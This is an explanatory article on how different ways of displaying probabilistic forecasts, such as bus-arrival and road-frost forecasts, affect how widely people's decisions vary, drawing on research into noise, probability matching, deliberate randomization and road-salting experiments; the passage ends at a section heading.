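# How forecast displays change the spread of people's decisions

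## What does it mean for choices under the same forecast to vary?

A bus rider checks an arrival forecast in an app and decides when to leave for the stop. Other riders who see the same forecast will leave earlier or later. The same rider, given the same forecast on two mornings, may leave after four minutes on one and after six on the other. The spread of choices is how widely decisions differ under the same forecast, across people or across one person's repeated decisions. Psychologists, economists and researchers in risk communication and visualization have all studied this spread, which depends partly on how the display presents the forecast.

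Many apps show a point estimate, a single best prediction with no sign of how far off it may be. In *When (ish) is My Bus?*, Kay, Kola and colleagues describe a rider, Susan, whose app predicts her bus in five minutes. She goes to buy coffee, but the bus makes up time and comes after two minutes, and she misses it. Her decision was reasonable given the number she saw. A probabilistic forecast, which gives probabilities for the possible outcomes, would have shown her that five minutes was the most likely time but that the bus might come after one minute or after nine.

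Researchers judge a decision made under such a forecast by its expected payoff, which is the sum of the choice's payoffs under each possible outcome, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) describe it as the average payoff a person would get by always making that choice in the same circumstances.

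Suppose a bus has a 15% chance of coming in 6 minutes and an 85% chance of coming in 10, and a rider can reach the stop at minute 6 or minute 10. The rider loses one point for each minute of waiting. A rider who arrives at minute 6 always catches the bus but loses 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 points on average by waiting. A rider who arrives at minute 10 never waits but has a 15% chance of missing the bus. If the rider has a job interview and would lose 60 points by missing the bus, arriving at minute 10 loses 0.15 × 60 = 9 points on average, so minute 6 is better. Someone heading home might lose only 10 points by missing the bus. Arriving at minute 10 then loses 1.5 points on average, so minute 10 is better. Both riders have read the forecast correctly and made the best choice for their situation, but they arrive four minutes apart.

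### How a forecast can look

Designers can draw the same probabilistic forecast in many ways, and a few of these recur across experiments. An interval marks a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, usually as a bar around the best estimate. A density plot is a curve that is higher where outcomes are more likely. The probability of any range is the area under that part of the curve, which the viewer has to judge by eye. A cumulative plot shows probability as height. For a bus forecast, the height at each minute is the chance that the bus has come by then. Fernandes and colleagues flipped theirs to show the chance that the bus was still to come, which is closer to what a rider wants to know.

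Other displays show outcomes that a viewer can count or watch. A quantile dotplot, which Kay and colleagues introduced, is a static chart that shows the distribution as a fixed number of equally likely dots. If a plot of bus arrival times has 20 dots, each stands for 5%, so 18 dots at eight minutes or later mean a 90% chance that the bus will take at least eight minutes. A rider willing to miss 3 buses in 50 can count three dots in from the left of a 50-dot plot and aim for that time. Padilla, Kay and Hullman describe three more displays in *Uncertainty Visualization*. An icon array, common in medicine, shows the probability of a yes-or-no event as a grid of small figures with some of them marked. An ensemble display draws several complete predictions on one chart, as on hurricane maps where each line is a path the storm might take. A hypothetical outcome plot, or HOP, is an animation in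 which each frame shows one outcome drawn at random from the forecast distribution, typically for about half a second.

A quantile dotplot places its dots at evenly spaced quantiles of the distribution, so the same forecast always produces the same picture. But two people who watch a hypothetical outcome plot (HOP) for a few seconds may have seen quite different draws.

### Outcomes, readings and choices

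The spread of outcomes, the spread of people's probability readings and the spread of their choices are easy to confuse. The spread of outcomes is the uncertainty in the forecast, such as whether the bus may come at minute 6 or minute 10. The spread of readings is how much people differ when asked what the chance is. Kay and colleagues had riders read probabilities from four displays and answer with a slider. Even for the 20-dot plot, which gave the least variable answers, they estimated a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points when the true chance was 50%, so answers of 40% and 60% were not unusual. The spread of choices is how much people differ in what they then do.

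People can read a forecast very differently and still make the same choice. If *p* is the chance that the bus comes early, the rider with the interview loses an average of 4(1 − *p*) points by going early and 60*p* by going late. The two are equal at *p* = 4/64, about 6%. Such riders could read the 15% as anything from 7% to 40% and, if they chose what was best given their reading, they would all go early. If missing the bus lost them 23 points instead of 60, the break-even chance would rise to 4/27, or 14.8%, and two riders who read 14% and 16% would make opposite choices. When riders choose this way, their choices differ only if their readings fall on both sides of the break-even chance.

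Luck also makes decisions harder to measure. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, each participant decided up to 40 times when to reach a bus stop. In one scenario they earned 8 coins for every minute of television at home and 14 for every minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for every minute at the stop. The coins they won depended on when the simulated bus came. The researchers therefore scored each decision by its expected payoff, as a share of the highest expected payoff available, and analysed the average score and its standard deviation separately. That standard deviation measures how consistent the quality of decisions was, which is not quite the same as the spread of choices, because someone who goes a little too early on one trial and a little too late on the next can get the same score twice.

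### Differences between people and within one person

Suppose three riders see the same forecast on two mornings and leave after these numbers of minutes:

| Rider | Departures | Own average | Squared distance of own average from 8 | Variance around own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 6 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 7 and 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 10 and 12 | 11 | 9 | 1 |

The average of all six departures is 8, and their variance (the average squared distance from 8) is (16 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 16)/6 = 7. This total is the sum of two parts. The between-person variance, which comes from lasting differences between people, is the variance of the riders' own averages, (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. The within-person variance, which comes from one person deciding differently when the same problem returns, is 1 for each rider. With only two mornings per rider, some of the 6 could be due to chance, since an average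 of two departures still reflects some day-to-day variation. More mornings would show how much. An observer who saw only one morning, with departures after 4, 9 and 10 minutes, could not tell how much of the difference was habit.

Within-person variance is hard to reconcile with expected-utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice. Sundh et al. (2025) point out in *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* that the theory implies a person will consistently make the same choice in similar situations, whereas a substantial body of research has found an element of chance in people's choices.

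Even professionals vary considerably when they judge the same case more than once. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, report that when software developers estimated the completion time for the same task on two separate days, their estimates differed by 71% on average. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, review an older survey in which surgeons judged the same cases more than once. Fewer than 10% of the answers reversed on only 2 of the 19 cases, between 20% and 29% reversed on 8 cases, and more than 40% reversed on one.

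The same review has an example of disagreement across people that is closer to the bus forecast, because some participants saw an evidence-based prognosis. Neurosurgeons estimated the chance that a patient with a severe brain injury would recover function within six months. The middle half of their estimates ran from 10% to 40% without the prognosis and from 10% to 50% with it. Seeing the same prognosis did not narrow the range, but because each surgeon gave only one estimate, we can't tell how much of that range was lasting disagreement.

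Estimates of how much a person's answers vary depend on how long researchers wait before repeating a question. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) puts the share of a person's error that varies by occasion at 0.20 or more when the second guess follows immediately, and at 0.49 or more when it comes three weeks later. A likely reason is that people remember their first answer. If so, researchers who repeat questions within the hour will understate within-person variance and mistake some of it for stable differences between people.

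### When there are only two options

Many decisions are yes or no, such as whether to take an umbrella. If we code yes as 1 and no as 0, and a share *p* of people choose yes, the variance of their choices is *p*(1 − *p*). The variance is zero when everyone makes the same choice and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when people split evenly.

A display that leads more people to the better option can increase the spread of decisions if most had been choosing the worse one. Suppose going early is better for every rider, but only 10% do so because the app shows a reassuring point estimate. The variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If a new display raises the share to 40%, the variance rises to 0.24. If a still better display raises the share to 90%, the variance falls back to 0.09, so a low spread doesn't prove that people are choosing well.

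The variance in choices under the same forecast can also be split into between-person and within-person parts. Suppose half of all riders go early each morning, which gives a variance of 0.25. If the same half always goes early and the other half never does, all of the variance is between people. If every rider has a 50% chance of going early each morning, all of it is within people. If half the riders go early on 80% of mornings and the rest on 20%, 0.16 is within people and 0.09 is between them. These three groups look alike on any one morning, so spread across people is weak evidence that anyone is choosing at random. Gilhooly and Sleeman, cited in *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making*, make the same point about courts: two judges who each follow a fixed rule will disagree if their rules differ.

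### Bias, variance and noise

Kahneman and colleagues explain the difference between bias and noise with teams at a shooting range. One team is biased because its shots land close together but well away from the bull's-eye, perhaps because the gunsight is bent. Another team's shots are centred on the bull's-eye but land all over the target, which makes that team noisy. Someone looking at the back of the target, where the bull's-eye is not visible, cannot tell whether a tight cluster is in the right place but can see which teams' shots are scattered. Researchers can therefore measure noise without knowing the right answer.

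In statistics, bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. The average squared error is bias² + noise². The six departures in the table have a variance of 7 whatever the best time to leave was. If the best time for everyone was 8 minutes, the bias is zero and the average squared error is 7. If it was 5 minutes, the riders left 3 minutes too late on average, and the average squared error is 9 + 7 = 16.

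*Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) describes how Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise further. Level noise is a consistent difference between people across cases, such as when one rider leaves earlier than the others whatever the forecast. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases, such as when one rider is cautious only if the forecast is very uncertain. Pattern noise includes occasion noise, which comes from temporary conditions such as fatigue or time pressure. Under one forecast, level noise and the stable part of pattern noise both appear as variance between people, and several forecasts are needed to tell them apart. Occasion noise is the variance within one person's repeated choices.

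Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that he and his co-authors define noise as "unwanted variability". They mainly have in mind an organization that wants to speak with one voice through interchangeable employees, such as insurance underwriters. Kahneman added that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical. Sundh et al. prefer a broader definition of noise as any variability that takes a probability distribution to describe, because whether variability is undesirable depends on one's perspective.

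The broader view suits bus riders better, since they are not interchangeable. Suppose the best time to leave really was 5 minutes for rider A, 8 for B and 11 for C, because they had different things to lose. Then the between-person variance of 6 is no error at all, and only the within-person variance of 1 is left to complain about. Kay and colleagues make room for such differences in their design requirements: a rider might accept being late to a meeting one time in 20 and take more risk on the way to a party. (Variety can even be useful in itself, when people who all choose alike get in each other's way.)

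Raftery (2014), in *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*, found the same variety of purposes among users of forecasts, from people with so little at stake that they do not need probabilities to people who calculate which action has the smallest expected loss. In between are those who mainly want to limit the risk of a bad outcome, such as the International Whaling Commission. To set a hunting quota for bowhead whales, the commission used a probability distribution for the number that hunters could take without shrinking the population, and made the 5th percentile the upper limit. A body that put more weight on the needs of the Inuit hunters could reasonably have chosen a higher figure from the same distribution. The commission's scientists had considered a formal calculation of costs and benefits but thought it would be impossible to agree on the relative costs.

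An experimenter can get round this by fixing the stakes, as Fernandes and colleagues did when they paid everyone in a scenario by the same coin rule. This removes differences in how much a missed bus matters to each person, so much of the remaining spread looks more like error. Some of it may still be reasonable, because a participant who dislikes gambling may go to the stop earlier than they would if they were only maximizing expected payoff.

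## Why do people who see the same forecast choose differently?

Paying everyone by the same rule removes one reason for people to choose differently, but several others remain. One rider may misread the chart. Another may read it correctly but use a different rule to decide when to leave, or waver between two departure times that seem equally good. Some of these reasons create differences between people, and others make the same person choose differently from one occasion to the next.

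### Stakes and attitudes to risk

People with the same stakes can still choose differently if their attitudes to risk differ. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen, in *Stable Randomization*, offered people a choice between a sure $15 and a gamble with a 55% chance of $25 and a 45% chance of $5. The gamble pays 0.55 × 25 + 0.45 × 5 = $16 on average, so someone who cares only about the average will take it. Economists represent dislike of risk with a utility function in which each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. For example, if the value of an amount is its square root, the gamble is worth 0.55 × 5 + 0.45 × 2.24 = 3.76 and the sure $15 is worth 3.87. Someone with that utility function will take the $15, and neither choice is a mistake.

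Agranov and colleagues note that most studies have found risk attitudes to be unstable from one kind of task to another, so these attitudes may add to within-person variance as well as between-person variance. Tastes may also shift from day to day. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) describes random utility models from economics, in which people always pick what they like best at that moment, but what they like best changes with their mood, information or company. Such changes would also add to within-person variance.

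People differ in how much a missed interview would hurt them and in how much they dislike gambling. A display can't change those differences, but it can show people the probabilities they need to act on them. Their decisions may then vary more because each person is choosing better.

### Errors in reading and calculation

A rider who always reads chances too high will leave at a different time from one who always reads them too low, which adds to between-person variance. A rider who reads a 15% chance as 10% on Monday and 20% on Tuesday adds to within-person variance. Sundh et al. distinguish this kind of error from random error that enters later, when someone has weighed the probabilities as given but does not carry out the choice reliably. A clearer display could reduce misreading but would do little to prevent slips in carrying out the choice. A researcher who records only departure times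 cannot tell which error occurred.

People may also read the number perfectly and still be unsure what to do with it. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) define the title term as a person's uncertainty about which decision would maximize their own expected utility. They ran online experiments with more than 3,000 people. In one task, participants stated the sure amount of money they valued as much as a gamble, then how certain they were, in percent, that their true valuation lay within a $1 window around that amount. They were less than fully certain in more than 80% of these decisions.

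The less certain people were, the less their answers responded to the probabilities. They treated likely events as less likely than they were and unlikely events as more likely. When people were fully certain, the median answer showed essentially no distortion. Less certain people also varied their answers more when they saw the same problem again. People who were unsure once tended to be unsure again, with a correlation of about 0.7 between repeated decisions.

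In Enke and Graeber's model, a person works out an answer with some error and, because the answer is unreliable, averages it with a default somewhere in the middle. If λ is the weight on the person's own calculation, the average answer is λ × (correct answer) + (1 − λ) × (default). Suppose the default is 50% and the forecast gives a 90% chance of a dry day. A person with λ = 0.75 acts as if the chance were 80%, and a person with λ = 0.5 acts as if it were 70%. If both would leave the umbrella at home only when they put the chance of a dry day above 75%, the first leaves it and the second takes it. Averaging with the default also makes a person's answers vary less, and even a very unsure person would say 50% every time if they gave the default all the weight.

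A display could considerably change how certain people are. When Enke and Graeber wrote the probabilities as algebraic expressions that people had to work out, or turned a simple gamble into one with several stages, people became less certain and their answers moved closer to the middle. A display that does the arithmetic for the viewer might do the reverse. Design may also affect where the middle lies. Zihlmann (2026) found in *Compressed Beliefs* that the design of a question induced an uninformative default, and that the beliefs people reported moved with it. This happened in the laboratory, in sports betting and in official inflation expectations. But people can also be unsure because they don't know how much they would mind a loss, which they can't learn from a forecast display.

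### Different rules, and probability matching

People who interpret a forecast the same way may still follow different decision rules, such as limiting the risk of a bad outcome or maximizing the average payoff. Fixed rules like these add only to the variance between people. Probability matching also makes one person's choices vary, because the person chooses each option as often as it is likely to be right instead of always choosing the most likely one.

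Suppose a forecast gives a 70% chance of rain every day, and you guess each day whether it will rain. If you always guess rain, you are right 70% of the time. If you match your guesses to the forecast, guessing rain on 70% of days and dry on 30%, you are right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. In a group where half the people always guess rain and half match, 85% of all guesses are for rain, and the variance is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Of this, 0.105 comes from variation within individual people's guesses and only 0.0225 from differences between people, so a difference in rules can show up mostly as inconsistency within individuals.

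Many people match probabilities even when they have a good idea of the odds. Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, told or showed students that 40 draws from a bag had produced 30 marbles of one colour and 10 of another. They then paid the students 50 cents for each correct guess about 20 more draws. On average, the students estimated the more common colour's share at 70%, close to the true 75%. Yet 46 of the 102 students in the analysis guessed that colour in exactly the proportion they had estimated, and only 14 guessed it every time.

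Some psychologists defend matching as a side effect of looking for patterns, because anyone who found a real pattern could be right more than 70% of the time. To test this explanation, Koehler and James asked half the students only how many times they would guess each colour, so those students could not exploit a pattern. They matched just as much as the others. When all the students later compared the two strategies, 18 of the 46 who had matched exactly ranked always guessing the more likely colour as better, so apparently they had not thought of it earlier.

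*Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, a later review by Koehler and James (2014), suggests that a 70% chance over ten rounds makes people think of seven outcomes of one kind and three of the other, and that they copy those numbers into their guesses. To test this, Koehler and James gave people ten games, each with a 70% chance of one outcome. When the same game came up ten times, 38% of people matched those numbers exactly and 44% always chose the likelier outcome. When the games looked different, with a wheel of fortune in one and a bingo cage in another, only 3% matched and 70% always chose the likelier outcome.

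This suggests that a display could reduce matching by drawing attention to which outcome is more likely today, and that a display of counts, such as seven wet days in ten, might encourage it. However, these experiments used games, not forecast displays. Explaining the better strategy would not persuade everyone, since 52 of the 102 students in the earlier experiment ranked matching higher even when shown both strategies.

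### Judging from a few imagined outcomes

People would also match if they made each guess by imagining one possible outcome. Someone who believes there is a 70% chance of rain would imagine a wet day, and so guess rain, 70% of the time. Someone who imagined three days and went with the majority would guess rain 78% of the time, and with five days 84%. Guesses based on one imagined day would be right 58% of the time, compared with 61% for three days and 63% for five. In *One and Done*, Vul and colleagues argue that taking a single sample, like imagining one day here, is best in many cases. The small gains in accuracy show why that could be true if each extra sample takes time.

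Denison, Bonawitz and colleagues (2012), in *Rational variability in children's causal inferences*, tested the idea with four- and five-year-olds. A block fell unseen into a machine from a bag with four red blocks for every blue one, and the children guessed its colour. Their guesses followed the proportions in the bag. If they had been trying to pick the most likely colour and sometimes making mistakes, they should have guessed red more often than that. In another experiment, the researchers selected the block in two steps, so that its likely colour no longer depended only on the number of blocks of each colour. The children's guesses still followed the probabilities.

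When children guessed three times, their guesses depended less on one another when they were made a week apart. Denison and colleagues compare this with a study in which Vul and Pashler asked adults twice for facts such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than one guess, and averaging helped more when the guesses were two weeks apart. We would expect this if a later guess is partly a fresh draw from what the person believes.

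Adults' choices in the ten games fit the sampling idea less well. Among people who did not always choose the likelier outcome of the repeated game, about two thirds chose it exactly seven times. Independent draws with a 70% chance would give exactly seven out of ten only 27% of the time, so many of these people probably divided their guesses deliberately. The games that looked different had the same 70% chance, so imagining a single outcome for each should have produced just as much variation, but most people's choices did not vary.

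In the studies that Koehler and James review, Wolford and colleagues found less matching when people had a second task to do, and Otto and colleagues found no difference. If people choose by mental sampling, distraction should increase matching, because it leaves less room for imagining several outcomes. Mental sampling may still explain some everyday judgments, particularly when nobody has stated the odds.

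If people decide by mentally sampling possible outcomes, most of the resulting variation is between the same person's choices on different occasions, but some is between people because they have different experiences to draw on. Sundh et al. describe the samples as past experiences that the situation happens to bring to mind. A display can state the probabilities or show samples in place of imagined ones, but it can't control whether a bus rider remembers the morning the bus came early.

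### Chance in the choice itself

A person may also aim for the better option and not always manage to choose it. Economists and psychologists often describe this with the logit choice rule. If A pays more than B by some difference on average, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−k × payoff difference)),

where k measures how sensitive the person is to the difference. When k is zero, the person might as well toss a coin. As k grows, the person comes closer to always making the best response, which is the choice with the highest expected payoff given their beliefs.

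Suppose a correct guess about the weather earns 5 coins. With a 70% chance of rain, guessing rain earns 3.5 coins on average and guessing dry earns 1.5, a difference of 2. With k = 0.5, exp(−0.5 × 2) = 0.37, so the person guesses rain 1/(1 + 0.37) = 73% of the time. With k = 2, exp(−2 × 2) = 0.018, so they guess rain 98% of the time. If everyone has the same k, all of the variance in guesses is within people, and it falls from 0.20 to 0.02 as k rises from 0.5 to 2. If people differ in k, some of the variance is between people.

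The drift diffusion model, which Agranov and Ortoleva also discuss, is one explanation of where k comes from. In this model, a person adds up noisy impressions and chooses A if the total reaches b first, or B if it reaches −b first. On average, each impression favours the better option by α times the difference in value. If the noise in each impression has a variance of 1 and the total takes many impressions to reach a threshold, the chance of choosing A approximately follows the logit rule with k = 2αb. A clearer display might raise α, while b depends on how long the person is willing to think. When the payoff difference is very small, a display would have to raise k a great deal to make people consistent, but they lose little by being inconsistent. For example, with a difference of 0.2 and k = 2, a person chooses the worse option 40% of the time and loses 0.2 each time they do.

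Guessing rain 73% of the time looks much like probability matching, but raising the prize would distinguish them. If a correct guess earned 10 coins instead of 5, the difference in expected winnings between the two guesses would be 4 coins, and someone with k = 0.5 would guess rain 88% of the time, while a person who matched would still guess rain 70% of the time.

### Do rewards and feedback reduce matching?

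Vulkan (2000), in *An Economist's Perspective on Probability Matching*, noted conflicting views about what "probability matching" meant and whether the data were valid. According to a note in Vecon Lab's *Probability Matching Experiment*, a program for running such studies, some economists and psychologists have found matching to be rare when people guess for money. Small payments evidently don't end it. When Koehler and James repeated their marble experiment with imaginary payments, 46 of 121 students matched exactly. That was a slightly smaller share than with real money, though the repeat also changed how students learned the odds.

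In *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002) combined large rewards, regular feedback and long training, and found that all three helped people choose the likelier option consistently. After every 50 guesses, participants saw how often they had been right and how often the best strategy would have been right. In an experiment with 300 guesses, 6 of 16 people at some point chose the likelier option at least 50 times in a row, compared with 8 of 12 in an experiment with 1,800 guesses. Shanks and colleagues saw their results as supporting rational choice theory, whereas Koehler and James were struck by how much prompting people had needed. Such slow learning matters more for someone who consults a forecast once a day, because 1,800 decisions would take them almost five years.

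Asking people to compare strategies changes their choices sooner than feedback does. In *Probability matching in risky choice*, Newell, Koehler and colleagues (2012) had 100 students predict 300 rolls of a simulated ten-sided die with seven sides of one colour and three of another. Some first answered a question that described two strategies, always choosing the likelier colour or matching their choices to the odds, and asked which would win more money. In the first 50 rolls, these students chose the likelier colour 83% of the time, and the others 77%. By the last 50 rolls, the question no longer made a reliable difference, but students who saw the result of every roll chose the likelier colour 87% of the time, against 78% for those who saw no results. The students already knew the die's odds, so the results gave them no new information about it. In an earlier experiment with only 50 rolls,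 feedback had made no reliable difference.

A sentence of advice beside a forecast could therefore help from the first day, while an app that reported the previous day's outcome might take months to have an effect. Neither would make everyone consistent, since 87% is well short of 100%.

### Varying choices on purpose

Under the logit rule, people should be least consistent when two options have nearly the same payoff. Agranov and Ortoleva found an exception when they asked 80 students to choose repeatedly between pairs of gambles. In one pair, one option always paid 17 tokens and the other paid 17 or 18 with equal chances. The second option paid only half a token more on average, but at most 6% of the students changed their answer when asked again. In another pair, one option had a 75% chance of paying 38 tokens and a 25% chance of paying 77, and the other paid 16 or 94 with equal chances.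 The riskier second option paid 7.25 tokens more on average, yet at least 39% of the students changed their answer.

Whether one option was clearly better mattered most, and the pattern remained after accounting for each student's attitude to risk. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) replicated the inconsistency and found that it was related to conflicts between noticeable features of the gambles, such as the probabilities of the extreme outcomes. Neither difficulty nor mental load explained it.

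Many of the students in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment varied their answers on purpose. When repetitions of a question were far apart, 90% of the students gave different answers at least once. Later, the researchers asked each question three times in a row, after telling the students they would. Tastes have little time to change in between, and there is nothing new to work out, but 71% still changed an answer. The researchers paid for only one randomly chosen decision, so the students could not reduce their risk by collecting winnings from several gambles. On some questions, students could also pay one token to let a simulated coin decide, and 29% did so at least once. Most of those who acknowledged giving different answers in a row said they did it deliberately, and they typically mentioned hedging or diversifying.

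Hedging can make sense to someone unsure of their own tastes. Suppose a cautious option seems worth $10 when you are thinking about losses and $4 when you are thinking about gains, while a bold option seems worth $4 when you are thinking about losses and $10 when you are thinking about gains. If you judge each option by its lower figure, both are worth $4. A coin toss between them might seem worth about $7 whether you are thinking about losses or gains, so you would rather toss the coin than choose either option outright.

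Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that the experiment can't rule out tastes that change within seconds. About 61% of the students varied their answers both when repetitions of a question were far apart and when they came in a row. Another 23% varied their answers only when the repetitions were far apart, which fits changing tastes or mistakes better than a wish to randomize. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), a later survey of this research, treats the wish to randomize as one cause of inconsistent choice, alongside changing tastes and mistakes.

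People sometimes randomize even when they are not close to indifferent between the options. *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023) reports an experiment in which most people chose to randomize in most questions. In an example from Agranov and Ortoleva's survey, people choosing between a sure amount and an even chance of $20 or nothing wanted, on average, to randomize for every sure amount from $5.30 to $12. The survey also cites a study of university admissions in Germany, where applicants submitted several rankings at once and only one, chosen at random, counted. Although they had no strategic reason to, 14% submitted rankings that contradicted each other.

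Deliberate randomizing makes a person's own choices vary, but some people do it much more than others. Agranov and colleagues had participants make the same choice 20 times on one screen, in two kinds of gamble and two kinds of game. Of the participants, 52% varied their choices in all four settings and 17% in none. People varied their choices just as much even when one draw settled all 20, so that the same option would win every time.

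In another version of the experiment, participants saw the choices one at a time and learned after each whether it was the one that counted. The share who varied their choices fell by more than 20 percentage points, to about 40%, on questions where one option was plainly better, and it stayed there when they went back to making 20 choices on one screen. The share did not fall when the choice was between a sure amount and a gamble. A display that presents a single decision might therefore stop some people from varying their choices when one option is plainly better, but probably not when they have to weigh safety against a higher average payoff.

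## What does a single best estimate do to the spread of choices?

In most of the experiments on matching and randomizing, people knew the odds or had a good idea of them, but people who see only a point estimate have to judge the odds themselves. If an app shows a forecast low of 33°F, for example, each reader must decide how likely other temperatures are. These judgments can narrow or widen the spread of choices.

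Suppose several road managers must decide whether to salt the roads tonight, and the forecast gives only a single low temperature, which is above 32°F. Salting costs $1,000. If a manager doesn't salt and the temperature falls to 32°F or lower, the damage costs $6,000. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) used these payoffs in experiments with students. Managers who take the forecast at face value expect no ice, so they all choose not to salt. But managers who suspect that the forecast may be wrong have to guess how wrong, and if their guesses differ, their choices may differ too.

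### Guessing the error

Salting pays if the chance of freezing multiplied by $6,000 is more than $1,000, so the break-even chance is one in six, or about 17%. Suppose two readers have the same costs and follow this rule, and each imagines that the actual low follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the forecast, but with a different standard deviation, *s*. Each reader's estimate of the chance of freezing is then Φ((32 − forecast)/*s*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. For a forecast of 33°F, the reader who imagines a standard deviation of 1°F gets Φ(−1), or 16%, and doesn't salt. The reader who imagines 5°F gets Φ(−0.2), or 42%, and salts.

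How much these guesses matter depends on the forecast. The table shows the chance of freezing that three readers would infer from four forecasts:

| Forecast low | Reader imagines *s* = 1°F | Reader imagines *s* = 3°F | Reader imagines *s* = 5°F | Who salts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31°F | 84% | 63% | 58% | All three |
| 33°F | 16% | 37% | 42% | The 3°F and 5°F readers |
| 35°F | 0.1% | 16% | 27% | The 5°F reader |
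| 37°F | Almost 0% | 5% | 16% | Nobody |

The three readers make different choices only at 33°F and 35°F. A reader who sees 33°F will salt if they imagine a standard deviation above about 1.03°F, but at 35°F it must be above 3.1°F. *From Delays to Densities* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) used a penalty of $3,000 in a later version of the task, so salting paid only above a 33% chance of freezing. With that penalty, a reader who sees 33°F should salt only if they imagine a standard deviation above 2.3°F.

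A single best estimate can lead everyone to the same expensive choice. In one of LeClerc's example forecasts, a low of 35°F came with a 20% chance of freezing, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.6°F. With errors of that size, a forecast of 33°F means a 39% chance of freezing, and leaving the roads unsalted costs about $2,300 on average, more than twice as much as salting them. Managers who all took the 33°F at face value would all leave the roads unsalted, so their choices would have no spread.

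### How much error do people expect?

Most people apparently know that weather forecasts are uncertain, even when nobody mentions it. As evidence, LeClerc cites a survey of the US public by Morss, Demuth and Lazo, *Communicating uncertainty in weather forecasts* (2008), and a 2010 study by Joslyn and Savelli. According to Raftery, Joslyn and Savelli found that users of ordinary forecasts had well-formed expectations about uncertainty but also expected forecasts to be biased, mostly without good reason.

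People's guesses about a forecast's bias can spread their choices as much as their guesses about its error. Suppose two managers see a forecast of 33°F and both assume a standard deviation of 3.6°F. One believes that forecasters play safe by predicting 3°F too cold, so he treats the forecast as 36°F, infers a 13% chance of freezing and doesn't salt. The other takes the forecast at face value, infers a 39% chance and salts. Raftery warns that such adjustments could have serious consequences when the forecast is a warning of extreme weather.

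LeClerc's students left a margin for error too. Of the 71 who saw only the forecast low and described their strategy, 21 said they used a cut-off temperature. Their average cut-off was 34.1°F, about two degrees above freezing, with a standard deviation of 1.3°F between students. Many students had no sharp cut-off, and one reported always salting at 32°F but only 70% of the time between 32°F and 35°F. So the spread probably included variation both between students and within each student's own choices.

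### The road-salting experiments

LeClerc, who worked with the psychologist Susan Joslyn at the University of Washington, had students decide whether to salt the roads on each of 120 simulated winter nights. After each decision, they saw the actual low temperature. Salting every night would have left them with $24,000 of their budget, and they earned a real dollar for every $1,000 above that.

In the first experiment, 304 students each saw one of four kinds of forecast. Some saw only the forecast low. Others also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, the same chance as a number of days in 100, or a recommendation based on the 17% rule about whether to salt. The forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F on half the nights and 6.5°F on the other half.

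LeClerc scored decisions by their expected cost. These are the results for students who saw the more accurate forecasts first:

| | Low only | Low and percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per night compared with the best choices, smaller errors | $140 | $91 |
| Standard deviation between students | $80 | $54 |
| Average loss per night, larger errors | $521 | $355 |
| Standard deviation between students | $224 | $240 |
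| Nights salted when the chance was 10–16% | 30% | 10% |
| Nights salted when the chance was 17–23% | 49% | 35% |

The percentage improved students' decisions on average. It also made decision quality more similar across students when the errors were small, but not when they were large.

The last two rows are closer to a measure of the spread of choices. When the chance was below 17%, the percentage reduced the variance of the choices from 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, as more students made the right choice. Just above 17%, the variance fell slightly, from 0.25 to 0.23, but this time because more students made the wrong choice. Each range covers several forecasts, so some of this variance reflects different responses to different nights. Students who saw the percentage and reported a cut-off put it at 31% on average, and hardly anyone mentioned comparing the cost of salting with the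 penalty. With the percentage, students no longer had to guess the forecast's error, but they still had to decide how high a chance justified salting.

A point estimate leaves out how large the forecast error is likely to be. LeClerc doubled the standard deviations but kept the forecast lows the same, so students who saw only the low could discover the change only from the outcomes. On a set of nights when salting was the right choice at either level of error, salting rose from 64% with the smaller errors to 72% with the larger ones among students who saw a percentage or a number of days. It fell from 63% to 58% among students who saw only the low or the low with a recommendation, although freezing had become more likely.

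A direct recommendation didn't bring students' choices closer together than a single number did. Students who received a recommendation did no better overall than those who saw only the forecast low, and they still left the roads unsalted on 51% of nights when the chance of freezing was 17–23%. In a second experiment, LeClerc explained the calculation behind the advice to some students and its long-run benefits to others, but neither explanation improved their decisions. Advice seemed more useful in a third experiment, which combined it with a stated chance of freezing. The standard deviation of students' average results was $72 when the chance was given as a percentage and $79 when it was given as a number of days, compared with $105 for the low alone. No group saw the chance without advice, so we can't tell how much the advice added.

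Students also trusted the forecasts more when they included a chance of freezing. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 2.58 with a percentage, 2.82 with a number of days and 2.14 with the low temperature alone. Trust was lower when the errors were larger, and LeClerc found that the size of the drop did not differ significantly between formats. Students who saw the less accurate forecasts first trusted the accurate ones less than other students did, and the format made no significant difference to their trust or the quality of their decisions. A stated probability may therefore do little for people who have already had a bad experience with a forecaster.

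### Official forecasts without a range

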